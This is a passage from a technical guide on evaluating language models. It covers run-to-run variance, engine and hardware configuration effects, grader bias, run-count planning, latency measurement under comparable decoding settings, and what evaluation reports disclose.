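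The same arithmetic applies to repeated runs of multimodal models. In *VMMU*, Dang, Vo and colleagues (2025) tested models on Vietnamese exam questions, each supplied as one image containing the text, the answer options and a diagram or other visual evidence. They ran five commercial models five times each on 210 of the 2,548 questions.

| Model | Average accuracy over five runs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.4% ± 1.7 |
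| o3 | 79.6% ± 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.7% ± 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.2% ± 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 54.7% ± 4.2 |

The models rank in the same order as on the full benchmark, and Dang and colleagues conclude that variation between runs does not affect their findings. That conclusion is safe for the large gaps, but if the ± figures are standard deviations between runs, o3's 3.9-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash has a standard error of 2.4 points, so these five runs are not enough to show which is better.

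The paper does not define the ± figures, and they look too large for rerun noise. At o3's accuracy of 79.6%, independent runs of 210 questions should have a standard deviation of at most 2.8 points, but its reported figure is 4.0. Four of the five models have figures above the maximum expected at their accuracy. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so chance may explain part of the excess. The figures could also measure something other than variation between runs, or the hosted services could have changed between runs.

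### Agents

An agent works through a task in many steps, running commands and reading the results, so an early difference has more opportunities to grow. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which ask an agent to fix real software issues. They tested each model with two scaffolds (the programs that give a model its tools and manage the conversation) and at two temperatures, running every combination ten times.

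The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8. Miller advises against using temperature 0 to reduce noise, and it did not lower the standard deviation in any of the six pairings of model and scaffold.

Two runs at temperature 0 show how a small difference can change the result. Qwen3-32B was asked to add a method to a class in the Django web framework, and its reasoning was identical in both runs for 93 tokens. One run then planned to search for the class, looked in a single file, and ended with a patch in the wrong place. The other planned to check the source code and searched a whole directory, which led to a working fix.

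Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that if scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs, an evaluator needs 9 runs per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and 36 runs for a 1-point improvement. These run counts treat the 500 tasks as fixed. One agent in the study solved 34.4% of the tasks on average, also with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard error of its score to 0.5 points for these tasks, but only to 1.6 points when the score is used to estimate performance on new tasks.

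An average score also doesn't show how consistently an agent succeeds at a task. The same agent solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts (pass@5) but only 15.5% in all five (pass^5). Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting pass^k alongside pass@k. Pass^k matters to anyone who plans to run the agent without checking its work.

An overall score can vary little between runs even when results on individual tasks vary a lot. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 test points. Fifteen passed every time, one failed every time and 16 gave mixed results. The overall quality index, on a scale of 100, had a standard deviation of only 0.94, because changes on different points partly canceled. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office software, Qwen scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another, while Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. With only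 one run each, either model could have appeared better.

### Estimating configuration shift

All the errors so far assume one fixed configuration. If other people will use a different engine or GPU, the variance has another term:

$$\text{Var} = C + \frac{B + W/K}{n}$$

$C$ is the variance between configurations, and increasing $K$ or $n$ does not reduce it. The evaluator estimates it by running the same questions several times in each configuration. Suppose three engines produce these scores.

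| Engine | Four runs (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60, 63, 62, 63 | 62 |
| B | 65, 62, 64, 61 | 63 |
| C | 58, 55, 57, 58 | 57 |

Within an engine, the variance between runs averages 2.4. The variance of the three engine averages is 10.3, of which rerun noise accounts for 2.4 / 4, or 0.6. The remaining 9.7 is the estimate of $C$, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.1 points. A hundred runs in engine A alone would reduce the rerun error in its average to 0.16 points but would not measure the 3.1-point standard deviation between engines.

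Three engines give only a rough estimate of $C$, and engines are not random draws from a population. If engine C adds a second start token, the evaluator should correct that error rather than average over it. The same design works for GPU types and batch sizes. It is especially useful with greedy decoding, because repeated runs on one idle machine can be identical while scores differ between machines, as Yuan and colleagues found.

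Evaluators should account for rerun noise before attributing a score difference to hardware. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran models on five computing clusters and found that AIME'24 scores, averaged over seeds, differed by up to 8 points for an OpenRS model and 6 points for DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B. With ten seeds per average and a standard deviation of about 6 points between single runs, chance would produce a typical spread of 4.4 points between the highest and lowest of five cluster averages, and a spread of more than 7.3 points one time in twenty. The 8-point spread is therefore modest evidence of a hardware effect, and the 6-point spread is very weak evidence.

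For agents, the computer they work on is part of the configuration. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran the same model, scaffold and Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks under six resource settings. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no resource cap than under the strictest setting, which stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources.

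Fewer crashes explain only part of that gain. Allowing three times the recommended resources cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% with no clear change in the score, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the cap entirely cut errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4, because agents could now use solutions that needed large packages or memory-heavy tests. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a statistics task in which some models run out of memory while installing a full set of Python data libraries. A model that writes the mathematics itself would pass with or without the cap, so the memory limit can change which model appears better.

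The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten samples each. Anthropic advises skepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups match. That threshold is a rule of thumb, since it is based only on tests of Claude models. Terminal-Bench has since adopted the study's calibration method, and its version 4.0 gives every task an eight-hour limit.

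The scaffold can shift scores too. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found that switching among the four scaffolds supplied with τ-bench, a customer-service test, changed one model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale of 0 to 1 and changed the models' ranking. Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested two models with three scaffolds each on 50 tasks and found paired differences of 0 to 8 points, with only the largest clearly different from zero. The smaller differences could still be real, because if two scaffolds disagree on a fifth of 50 tasks, the gap has a standard error of about 6 points. The scaffolds differed more clearly in token use, with one using up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another.

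Repeating runs also doesn't correct for faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. When Terminal-Bench (2026) revised 28 tasks for version 2.1, the largest gains came on tasks where outdated software, unsuitable resource limits or bad instructions had caused failures. Rerunning the old version would have reproduced many of those failures and made the wrong score look more precise.

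### Variation from the grader

If a language model grades the answers, it may score the same answer differently each time. With $J$ grades per answer, the term $W/K$ becomes $(W + G/J)/K$, where $G$ is the variance between grades of one answer. The evaluator can estimate $G$ by regrading saved answers, without rerunning the model under test.

This randomness is often the smaller problem. In *AgentLens*, 60.5% of the variance between runs came from whether the agent's work passed formal checks. The next two components accounted for 18.1% and 16.2%, and some of that variation must reflect real differences in the work.

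Bias in the grader is more serious, because averaging does not remove it. The benchmark company Fronset reports that, in its own data of 105,928 judgments, judges gave the first answer they saw an average of 7.82 out of 10 and the last 7.55 (*First-Shown Answers Score Higher, so Small Gaps Are Noise*). Fronset ranks a model once its 95% interval is within 0.2 points either way, a margin smaller than the 0.27-point effect of position.

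Showing each answer in every position equally often removes this effect from a comparison. Didenko and colleagues cite a test of a GPT-4 judge in which varying the order gave 62.5% agreement with human judgments, a small improvement over the 60.9% from repeated grading at the same cost.

A judge can also shrink the differences between models. Suppose it accepts 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. A model with a true accuracy of 80% then scores 80%, but a model with a true accuracy of 40% scores 50%, so a 40-point gap shrinks to 30. The evaluator can estimate both acceptance rates by grading a few hundred answers by hand, then use them to correct the scores. The final error bar should include the uncertainty in those rates.

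Graders that use fixed rules have no random noise but can still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues audited one that gave 0.987 to both a correct set of trade records and an invented set, because it checked the format and the agent's own report instead of the data. It also gave an empty submission 0.648. To catch such errors before the main run, the evaluator should test any grader on a correct answer, a wrong answer in perfect format and an empty answer.

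### Choosing the number of runs

Five pilot runs on all the questions, or on a random hundred, are enough to choose $K$. If a question has $c$ correct answers out of five, its within-question variance is $\frac{5}{4} \cdot \frac{c}{5}\left(1 - \frac{c}{5}\right)$, and $W$ is the average of these variances over the questions. $B$ is the variance of the question averages, minus $W/5$.

For a claim about new questions, $K = 10W/B$ runs bring the standard error within 5% of the lowest value that reruns can reach. In the 30-question example, that means 6 runs. If the error is still too large, the test needs more questions, and Miller gives a formula for how many.

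To compare two models on the same fixed questions, the evaluator first decides the smallest gap $\delta$ that matters. An 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level requires

$$K = \frac{7.85\,(W_A + W_B)}{n\,\delta^2}$$

With $W = 0.09$ for both models, detecting a 5-point gap on 30 questions takes 19 runs per model, and detecting a 2-point gap on 500 questions takes 8. Ten runs on 30 questions, the minimum that Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend, would reliably detect only gaps of about 7 points or more.

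The evaluator should fix $K$ before looking at which model is ahead, because adding runs until a gap becomes significant will eventually make noise look like a real difference. Repeating a few pilot runs on a second engine or GPU type helps show whether increasing $K$ is the right next step. If scores from the two configurations differ by more than the target standard error, the evaluator should use the remaining budget to find out why.

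## Measuring latency under comparable settings

Decoding settings change how long a model takes to answer as well as what it answers. For a request that returns $N$ tokens, the definitions of TTFT and TPOT given earlier imply

$$\text{total time} = \text{TTFT} + (N-1) \times \text{TPOT}$$

A setting can affect any of the three terms. The table lists the main effects but omits the changes in length that rounding can cause whenever the computation changes.

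| Setting | TTFT | TPOT | Output length $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, top-k, top-p | Hardly | Slightly to strongly, depending on the sampler | Often |
| Prompt length, image resolution | Strongly | Slightly, through a larger KV cache | Sometimes |
| Prefix caching | Strongly, for repeated prompts | No | No |
| Request rate, batch limit | Strongly, through queueing | Strongly | No |
| Speculative decoding | Slightly | Strongly | No |
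| Length limit, ignoring the stop token | No | No | Strongly |

### Output length

Ding and colleagues timed several decoding rules with Llama-3-8B on one A100 and reported 25.43 milliseconds per token for greedy decoding, 26.13 for top-k, 26.24 for min-p and 26.34 for top-p. At those rates, a 500-token answer takes 12.7 seconds with greedy decoding and 13.2 seconds with top-p, whereas a 700-token answer takes 17.8 seconds with greedy decoding. Over 500 tokens, switching from greedy decoding to top-p adds about as much time as generating 18 more tokens with greedy decoding.

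If answers end naturally, sampling can look faster or slower than greedy decoding simply because its answers are shorter or longer. For example, if greedy answers average 700 tokens and top-p answers average 500, top-p takes 26% less time per answer, even though it takes 3.6% more time per token.

Repetition loops distort the mean further. At the greedy rate above, an answer that repeats itself until it reaches a 32,768-token limit takes almost 14 minutes. One such answer among 100 adds about 8 seconds to the mean and barely changes the median.

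Engine defaults can also distort latency comparisons by changing answer length. Pape and colleagues found that the DeepSeek model's GPQA answers were over 9,000 tokens shorter with Ollama than with transformers. At 25 milliseconds per token, that difference alone would make Ollama look nearly four minutes faster per question.

### The cost of choosing a token

The model's last step computes the logits by multiplying a vector by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Greedy decoding then needs only the largest logit. A standard sampler writes all the logits to the GPU's memory, reads them back, turns them into probabilities and draws a token. Top-p also has to find the most probable tokens, which a simple implementation does by sorting the whole vocabulary.

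The sampler's work grows with the batch size because it has to process a separate set of logits for each request. With 64 requests and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, that is 9.7 million logits per step. At small batch sizes, the matrix multiplication takes about the same time for 16 requests as for one, because the GPU reads the matrix once for the whole batch.

Ruiz, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *FlashSampling*, measured the time spent computing the logits and the time spent choosing a token. The table gives the second as a share of the combined time on an RTX 3090.

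| Batch size | Standard sampler | Gumbel sampler | FlashSampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3% | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| 16 | 12.9% | 6.6% | 2.3% |
| 64 | 28.7% | 11.4% | 6.0% |
| 256 | 26.9% | 11.8% | 6.2% |

The Gumbel sampler uses the same method as SGLang's seeded sampling, which avoids computing probabilities. FlashSampling applies this method during the matrix multiplication that produces the logits, one section of the vocabulary at a time, and never stores the full set of logits.

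These shares exclude the rest of the model, which takes most of the time per token. In complete vLLM runs on B200 GPUs, FlashSampling cut TPOT by up to 10.2% for Qwen3-1.7B and 8.7% for Qwen3-8B, but by less than 3% for models with 32 and 70 billion parameters. Larger models spend more of each step in their other layers. The runs with and without FlashSampling both sampled at temperature 0.6, so the comparison measures the time saved by a faster sampler, not the extra time sampling takes over greedy decoding.

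When a model is split across GPUs, choosing the next token takes a larger share of the time. Each GPU computes the logits for part of the vocabulary, and a standard engine collects all of them before choosing. FlashSampling sends only the best candidate from each section of the vocabulary. At batch size 256, going from one GPU to eight reduced the combined time for logits and sampling from 853 to 689 microseconds with the standard sampler, and from 677 to 150 microseconds with FlashSampling.

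Top-k and top-p sampling can take much longer than plain sampling. Park and colleagues measured vLLM's throughput on an H100 without the filters, with vLLM's previous sampler, and with their own sampler, Qrita. Qrita discards most of the vocabulary in one pass and then searches for the cutoff without sorting. The table gives throughput in thousands of tokens per second for 256-token prompts and 1,024-token answers. The last two columns use top-k = 50 and top-p = 0.9.

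| Model | Filters skipped | Previous sampler | Qrita |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 14.8 | 12.4 (−16%) | 14.5 (−2%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 15.6 | 11.5 (−26%) | 15.5 (−1%) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 30.1 | 19.3 (−36%) | 28.6 (−5%) |

The previous sampler slowed gpt-oss-20b the most because that model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token but has a vocabulary of 201,088. The rest of each step is quick, so sampling takes a larger share of the step's time. With 1,024-token prompts and 256-token answers, prefill made up more of the work and the loss was 18%.

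Qrita is now vLLM's default Triton sampler for top-k and top-p. Tests of the same model on the same GPU could therefore show that these filters reduce throughput by a third or hardly at all, depending on the vLLM version.

A percentage slowdown measured on a slow setup also may not apply to a fast one. Top-p added 0.9 milliseconds per token in the A100 test, or 3.6% of the 25 milliseconds each token took. Qwen3-8B took 3.9 milliseconds per token in the B200 test, so the same 0.9 milliseconds would be 23%, although the sampler would probably run faster on the newer GPU too.

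### Comparing greedy decoding on one engine with sampling on another

Han and Qu (2026), in *Decomposing Runtime, Kernel, and Quantization Speedups via a Matched FP16 Intermediate*, timed Llama 3.1 8B on RTX A5000 GPUs. Their first comparison used greedy decoding in an engine built on the transformers library, but unfiltered sampling at temperature 1 in vLLM. They argued that this mismatch did not materially affect throughput because choosing a token takes microseconds, the rest of each decoding step takes milliseconds, and every answer had the same fixed length.

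Han and Qu then repeated the test with greedy decoding everywhere. With 64 users, vLLM's speed advantage at FP16 fell from 7.56 times to 1.90 times. The rerun also raised the transformers engine's maximum batch from 8 requests to 64, so the drop alone doesn't show that the decoding mismatch had mattered. Han and Qu expect the batch limit to explain most of the drop and leave testing the two changes separately to future work.

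Their throughput figures already support a stronger conclusion.

| Engine | First comparison | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| transformers-based, FP16 | 241 tokens/s, greedy, batches of up to 8 | 998 tokens/s, greedy, batches of 64 |
| vLLM, FP16 | 1,822 tokens/s, sampled | 1,898 tokens/s, greedy |
| vLLM, 4-bit weights | 2,559 tokens/s, sampled | 2,574 tokens/s, greedy |

The transformers engine used greedy decoding both times, so the decoding rule cannot explain why its throughput quadrupled. The vLLM setups switched from sampling to greedy decoding, but their throughput rose only 4% and 1%. Those gains alone would have widened vLLM's lead, so the switch cannot have caused the lead to drop from 7.56 to 1.90.

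Even the 4% gain is uncertain. The first comparison was a single run, and in a separate set of five runs the 4-bit setup averaged 2,391 tokens per second, 7% below its first result. That difference between sessions is larger than either gain.

The argument therefore holds for this test, in which an 8-billion-parameter model took 25 to 35 milliseconds per step, used no filters and wrote answers of a fixed length. It would fail if answers could end naturally, or with vLLM's previous top-k and top-p sampler, which reduced a similar model's throughput by 16%. It is also doubtful for a small model on a fast GPU.

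An easily overlooked batch limit had a much larger effect than the decoding rule. When 64 requests arrive together and the engine runs eight at a time, the last eight wait for seven earlier batches to finish. Comparisons of complete systems can hide such causes. Han and Qu describe MLPerf Inference as the field's standard benchmark and note that it reports numbers for the whole stack. Those numbers can help a buyer choose a system, but on their own they don't separate the effects of the engine, number format and decoding settings.

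### Request rate

Kong, Shavit and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving*, give a simple formula for how load affects response time. They split the average time $L$ into a fixed cost $C_1$ and a cost $C_2$ for each request in progress, so that $L = C_1 + B\,C_2$ with $B$ requests in progress. In a stable system, $B$ equals the arrival rate $\lambda$ multiplied by the average time $L$ that a request stays. Substituting this gives

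$$L = \frac{C_1}{1 - \lambda C_2}$$

If $C_1$ is 5 seconds and $C_2$ is 0.5 seconds, the average response takes 5.6 seconds at 0.2 requests per second, 10 seconds at 1 request per second and 25 seconds at 1.6 requests per second. The formula fitted measurements from a vLLM server across several models and combinations of prompt and answer length. It does not apply to a server that has run out of capacity, where response times become erratic.

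Response time rises steeply near the limit, so a small difference in speed between two setups can produce a large difference in response time at a high request rate but a negligible one at a low rate. In the example, raising $C_2$ by 10% increases response time by 1% at 0.2 requests per second and by 67% at 1.6.

Some load tests keep a fixed number of requests in progress instead of sending requests at a fixed rate. A slower engine then receives new requests less often, so its queue doesn't grow as it would if users sent requests independently. This design suits offline benchmarks, where the evaluator controls how many requests are open. A fixed arrival rate is better for predicting how a public service will respond.

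### Speculative decoding and temperature

Speculative decoding uses a small model to draft several tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass. The large model keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one it rejects and supplies the next token itself. If each drafted token has the same chance $\alpha$ of acceptance and a draft has $k$ tokens, the average number of tokens gained per cycle is

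$$E = \frac{1-\alpha^{k+1}}{1-\alpha}$$

With drafts of four tokens, a cycle yields 4.1 tokens at an acceptance rate of 90%, 3.4 at 80% and 1.9 at 50%.

Temperature affects TPOT by changing how often the large model accepts drafted tokens. Under greedy decoding, it accepts a drafted token only if it would have chosen the same one. Under sampling, the standard rule is to accept the token with a probability that keeps the output distribution the same as the large model's. With this rule, the average acceptance rate equals the overlap between the draft model's and the large model's distributions.

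In the five-city example at temperature 1, the large model gives Canberra 63.6%, Sydney 23.4% and the other cities 13%. Suppose the small model gives Canberra 50%, Sydney 37% and the other cities the same probabilities as the large model. Sampling would accept the draft 86.4% of the time, which is the overlap between the two distributions (50 + 23.4 + 13). Greedy decoding would always accept it because both models rank Canberra first. If the small model instead gave Sydney 63.6% and Canberra 23.4%, sampling would accept the draft 59.8% of the time and greedy decoding would always reject it.

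A higher temperature can raise or lower the acceptance rate, depending on the two models and the text. Kong and colleagues set the acceptance rate artificially, so their experiments show how the rate affects latency but not how much temperature changes the rate. Evaluators have to measure the effect of temperature for their own models and prompts.

Load matters here too. Let $r$ be the request rate as a share of the maximum that the formula allows without speculative decoding. If speculative decoding multiplies the fixed cost by $R_1$ and the cost per request in progress by $R_2$, then

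$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1 - R_2\,r}{R_1\,(1-r)}$$

With $R_1 = 0.5$ and $R_2 = 1.2$, speculative decoding doubles the speed on an idle server. The speedup falls to 1.6 times at half the maximum rate and disappears at 71%. At 80%, responses take two and a half times as long as without speculative decoding. In the measurements, $R_1$ was always below 1, but $R_2$ was usually above 1 unless the acceptance rate was very high. Longer drafts helped on an idle server but tended to hurt on a busy one.

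An evaluator who wants to isolate the effect of sampling on latency should turn speculative decoding off. If the deployed product uses it, the report should give the draft length and the acceptance rate at each temperature tested.

### Caches, warm-up and different machines

Prefix caching can make the second of two tests look faster. Suppose an evaluator sends 200 prompts with greedy decoding and then the same 200 with sampling. During the second pass, the server may still have the prompts cached and skip most of the prefill, which gives sampling a shorter time to first token (TTFT) because it ran second. The evaluator can prevent this by turning the cache off, clearing it between passes, or filling it before both. If the product's requests share the same long instructions, filling the cache first gives a more realistic TTFT.

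The first few requests after a launch are often slow because the engine may still be compiling kernels or reserving memory. If the first request takes 5 seconds and the next nine take 1 second each, the mean is 1.4 seconds, which matches neither the first request nor the later ones. Ruiz and colleagues warmed up by running each kernel 25 times before they started timing.

An evaluator can leave such questions to a timing tool's defaults without noticing. The documentation for an older version of vLLM's `vllm bench latency` command lists these default values.

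| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Prompt length | 32 tokens |
| Output length | 128 tokens |
| Batch size | 8 |
| Warm-up runs | 10 |
| Timed runs | 30 |
| CUDA graphs | On |
| Conversion of tokens to text | Included in the time |

Timing a 32-token prompt gives little information about TTFT for a long document, and a reasoning model usually writes far more than 128 output tokens. The same page lists prefix caching as off but also as on by default in vLLM's V1 engine, so setting the option explicitly is safest. That version also stopped using CUDA graphs once a sequence exceeded 8,192 tokens, so generation could slow down partway through a long chain of thought, and the speed of the first thousand tokens would not predict the speed of the rest.

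Running times can also differ between machines with the same specification, and Ruiz and colleagues saw large differences at one cloud provider. For their multi-GPU tests, they reported the fastest of five runs, because interference from other work can slow a run but rarely speeds one up. This is sensible for comparing two kernels, but it understates the delays users experience.

Repeated runs also help identify unreliable results. In the B200 tests, the change in TPOT had a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points in every case except Qwen3-1.7B at batch size 64, where it was 3.6 points and the average saving was 0.4%. A single run of that case could have shown a clear gain or loss, and Ruiz and colleagues marked the result as unreliable.

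After an hour of heavy load, a GPU may heat up and lower its clock speed, which raises the measured latency of whichever setup the evaluator tests last. Alternating between the two setups on one machine spreads this slowdown over both. If the evaluator has several machines, each should run every setup, because otherwise a difference between machines could be mistaken for a difference between settings.

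### What the clock includes

For hosted models, Li and colleagues measure TTFT at the client, so it includes network delay and any wait in the provider's queue. They calculate speed by dividing the number of output tokens by the time after the first token. TPOT covers the same period but excludes the first token, so their speed is higher than the inverse of TPOT, by 0.2% for a 500-token answer and by a factor of two for a two-token answer.

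Reasoning models complicate both measures. If the API hides the chain of thought, the first visible token may arrive long after the first generated one. With 2,000 hidden tokens at 10 milliseconds each, the user waits 20 seconds before any text appears. An evaluator who counts only visible tokens would report a very long TTFT and too small an $N$. The timing record should include the time to the first visible token and, where the API reports it, the number of hidden tokens.

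The client may also receive several tokens in one message, particularly with speculative decoding, so counting messages can give the wrong $N$. Using the API's token count is safer.

Pictures add work before the first token. The software must load and resize the picture, a vision encoder must process it, and the language model must run prefill over the resulting image tokens. The scanned page in the earlier Qwen2.5-VL example takes 9,600 tokens at full size and at most 1,280 under the lower limit, so a comparison with different limits mostly measures prefill. If one client resizes the picture before the clock starts and another leaves that to the server, their TTFTs cover different work. Upload time also counts, and a 5-megabyte picture takes 2 seconds to send over a 20-megabit-per-second connection.

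A longer prompt does not always slow down the answer. In *Replay Before You Reply*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the picture and the question in the prompt, roughly doubling its length, and timed nine open models on a tenth of each of 12 benchmarks.

| Model family | Average time, normal prompt | Average time, repeated prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3.12 s | 3.28 s |
| Gemma 3 | 2.32 s | 2.16 s |
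| MiniCPM-V and MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 4.81 s | 4.84 s |

Seven of the nine models wrote shorter answers with the repeated prompt, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may have offset the extra prefill time. The total times are consistent with that but do not prove it, because they depend on both TTFT and output length. A run with fixed output length would show how much time the second picture adds.

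On a phone, timers in the app are imprecise because they include calls between programming languages and other overhead, and they cannot separate prefill from decode. *LM-METER* (Wang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) places its timers inside the inference engine, before and after each phase. It times softmax and sampling separately from the rest of decode, so it can directly measure how long choosing a token takes. It uses a clock that only moves forward, since a phone may correct its ordinary clock during a test.

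The profiler LM-Meter reduced throughput by 2.58% in prefill and 0.99% in decode when the phone was in its most restrictive power-saving mode. This slowdown is small enough for most comparisons but similar to the 3.5% drop in throughput that Ding and colleagues measured for top-p. An evaluator comparing two settings should therefore use the profiler for both or neither.

Phones lower their clock speed to save power and avoid overheating. Wang and colleagues note that these effects tend to develop gradually, so a short test on a cool phone may not predict the speed of a long answer. The evaluator should fix the power mode, let the phone cool between runs and record the battery level. Parameter count is a poor guide to speed, even on one phone. On a Pixel 8 Pro, Qwen2.5 generated 17.3 tokens per second and the older Qwen1.5 generated 22.8, although both have 0.5 billion parameters.

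### A protocol with two measurements

An evaluator who wants to know whether a setting is slower needs both a fixed-length run, which measures the speed of the system, and a natural-length run, which measures the latency users experience.

1. **Match everything except the setting under test.** This includes the engine version, number format, prompt template, batch limit, prefix caching, CUDA graphs, speculative decoding and image resolution. Use a deterministic mode for both setups or neither, since it can slow generation more than any sampler.

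2. **Warm up the engine.** Send at least ten requests of the same kind as the real ones and discard their times.

3. **Run the fixed-length test.** Make every request generate the same number of tokens, such as 500, by ignoring the end-of-sequence token and removing stop sequences. Check the token counts afterwards. Text written past its natural end can become repetitive, which may make it unusually easy to draft, so don't judge speculative decoding by this run alone.

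4. **Run the natural-length test.** Use real prompts, the product's own settings and a limit high enough for complete answers. Record the output length and the reason each answer stopped. Report answers that reached the limit separately, because their times depend on the limit.

5. **Repeat both tests under load.** Start with one request at a time, then use the rate expected in service. To find that server's limit, Kong and colleagues first tested it with many requests open at once, then ran a series of evenly spaced rates below the maximum.

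6. **Alternate the setups and repeat.** Send the same prompts to both, compare the times prompt by prompt, and spread five alternating runs of each setup over different hours or days.

7. **Report percentiles.** Give the median, 95th and 99th percentiles of TTFT, TPOT and total time, along with the mean, the number of requests and the number of failures. Li and colleagues recommend publishing percentiles for hosted services because a count of "slow" responses cannot be reproduced unless the threshold is public.

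Tail latency can rise even when median latency does not. In one test by Park and colleagues, with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and top-p alone, Qrita cut the median total time from 5.63 to 5.25 seconds and left the median TTFT at 76 milliseconds, but the 99th percentile of TTFT rose from 141 to 179 milliseconds. An operator who promises a fast first token to nearly all users might consider that a regression.

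Estimating high percentiles takes many requests. With 100 requests, there is a 37% chance that none of them belongs to the slowest 1%, so the measured 99th percentile depends largely on chance. With 1,000 requests, about ten belong to that group. Evaluators with fewer than a few hundred requests should report no percentile above the 95th. They should also calculate the percentiles of total time directly. The formula at the start of this section holds for each request but not for percentiles, because the request with the slowest first token is rarely the one with the slowest decode.

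Together, the two measurements explain the difference in average time. In the earlier example, top-p answers were 200 tokens shorter than greedy ones, which saved 5.1 seconds at the greedy rate. In the fixed-length run, top-p took 0.5 seconds longer than greedy decoding to generate 500 tokens. The net saving of 4.6 seconds therefore comes entirely from shorter answers, and the evaluator should check whether those answers are still correct.

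## Deciding what an evaluation report must state

Other people can check a score or a response time only if they know how the evaluator obtained it. How much they need to know depends on whether they want to reproduce the model's text, the score or just the conclusion.

### Three levels of reproducibility

The strictest level of reproducibility requires a second run to produce exactly the same tokens as the first for every question.

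The next level is the same score within the stated error. If two evaluations give scores $s_1$ and $s_2$ with standard errors $e_1$ and $e_2$, the scores agree when

$$|s_1 - s_2| \le 1.96\sqrt{e_1^2 + e_2^2}$$

Two correct evaluations will fail this test about 5% of the time by chance. If both use the same questions, the standard errors should cover only the variation between runs. They should also be small, because with large standard errors even very different scores pass the test. In the earlier 30-question example, a single run had a standard error of 5.5 points with the questions held fixed, so any second score within 15 points of the first would count as a successful reproduction.

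The loosest level requires only the same conclusion, such as "model B is more accurate than model A". Two evaluations can reach the same conclusion with different scores. For example, B still leads if a different engine lowers both models' scores by 5 points. Evaluations can also reach opposite conclusions when their scores match. If B leads by half a point in one evaluation and A leads by half a point in the next, all the scores may agree within their errors.

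| Use | Level needed |
|---|---|
| Debug a code change or replay a dangerous answer | Same tokens |
| Verify a published score or a leaderboard entry | Same score |
| Check whether a hosted model has changed | Same score, on the same questions |
| Choose a model, or show that a training method helps | Same conclusion |
| Show that a product meets a safety threshold | Same conclusion, in the configuration the product uses |

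The safety case needs to include the actual configuration because the engine can affect how readily a model complies with harmful requests. Pape and colleagues ran DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B on JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to get around safety training, and found that its vulnerability varied by 8.9 percentage points depending on the engine. A model tested in transformers and deployed in Ollama could therefore meet a threshold in testing but not in use.

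### What papers and databases disclose

To find out what researchers report, Pape and colleagues collected more than 35,000 papers accepted by five leading machine learning and language conferences from 2023 to 2025. They used a keyword filter and a language model to find 9,018 papers in which researchers ran open-weight text models themselves. The table shows how many of these papers provide each kind of evidence about the software.

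| Evidence | Papers | Share of the 9,018 |
|---|---|---|
| A link to code or a project page | 6,761 | 75% |
| A direct link to a GitHub repository | 6,098 | 68% |
| A GitHub repository that contains code | 5,638 | 63% |
| A GitHub repository that specifies its software environment | 3,860 | 43% |

The 3,860 repositories in the last row are about 63% of all the GitHub repositories, or 68% after excluding the 460 that were empty, deleted or contained only documentation. Another 663 papers linked to other sites, which the survey did not check for an environment, so up to 50% of papers could have one.

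Even an environment file may not show which version of the engine was used. If the file lists "vllm" without a version number, someone who installs it a year later gets a newer release, possibly with different defaults. Pape and colleagues therefore treat these files as a sign that researchers intended their work to be reproducible, not as proof that it is.

Of the 2,257 papers without a code link, 36% named the engine, as did 39% of the papers with unusable repositories. The other 1,717 papers in these two groups, 19% of the total, provided neither usable code nor the engine's name, although the choice of engine alone changed one benchmark score by 16.6 points.

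Databases of published results have larger gaps. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiled results for 5,816 models and checked whether 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric included the minimum settings needed to repeat a test. For ordinary benchmarks, the minimum was only the temperature and the output limit. At least one required setting was missing from 96.5% of the combinations. The temperature was missing from 93.9% and the output limit from 95.6%.

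These figures probably overstate how much evaluators fail to disclose. Some temperatures may appear in a paper's appendix but not in the database, and some recent hosted models have no adjustable temperature. Among 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both the developer and an outside evaluator, the developers' entries listed none of the basic settings, while the outside evaluators' entries listed 16.6% of them on average. Part of this gap may exist because outside evaluators more often publish harness logs, which software can convert automatically.

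The missing settings still matter to anyone who relies on the database. When several organizations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the 5% threshold ignores sampling error, but readers cannot tell which ones without the settings.

### What existing guidance covers

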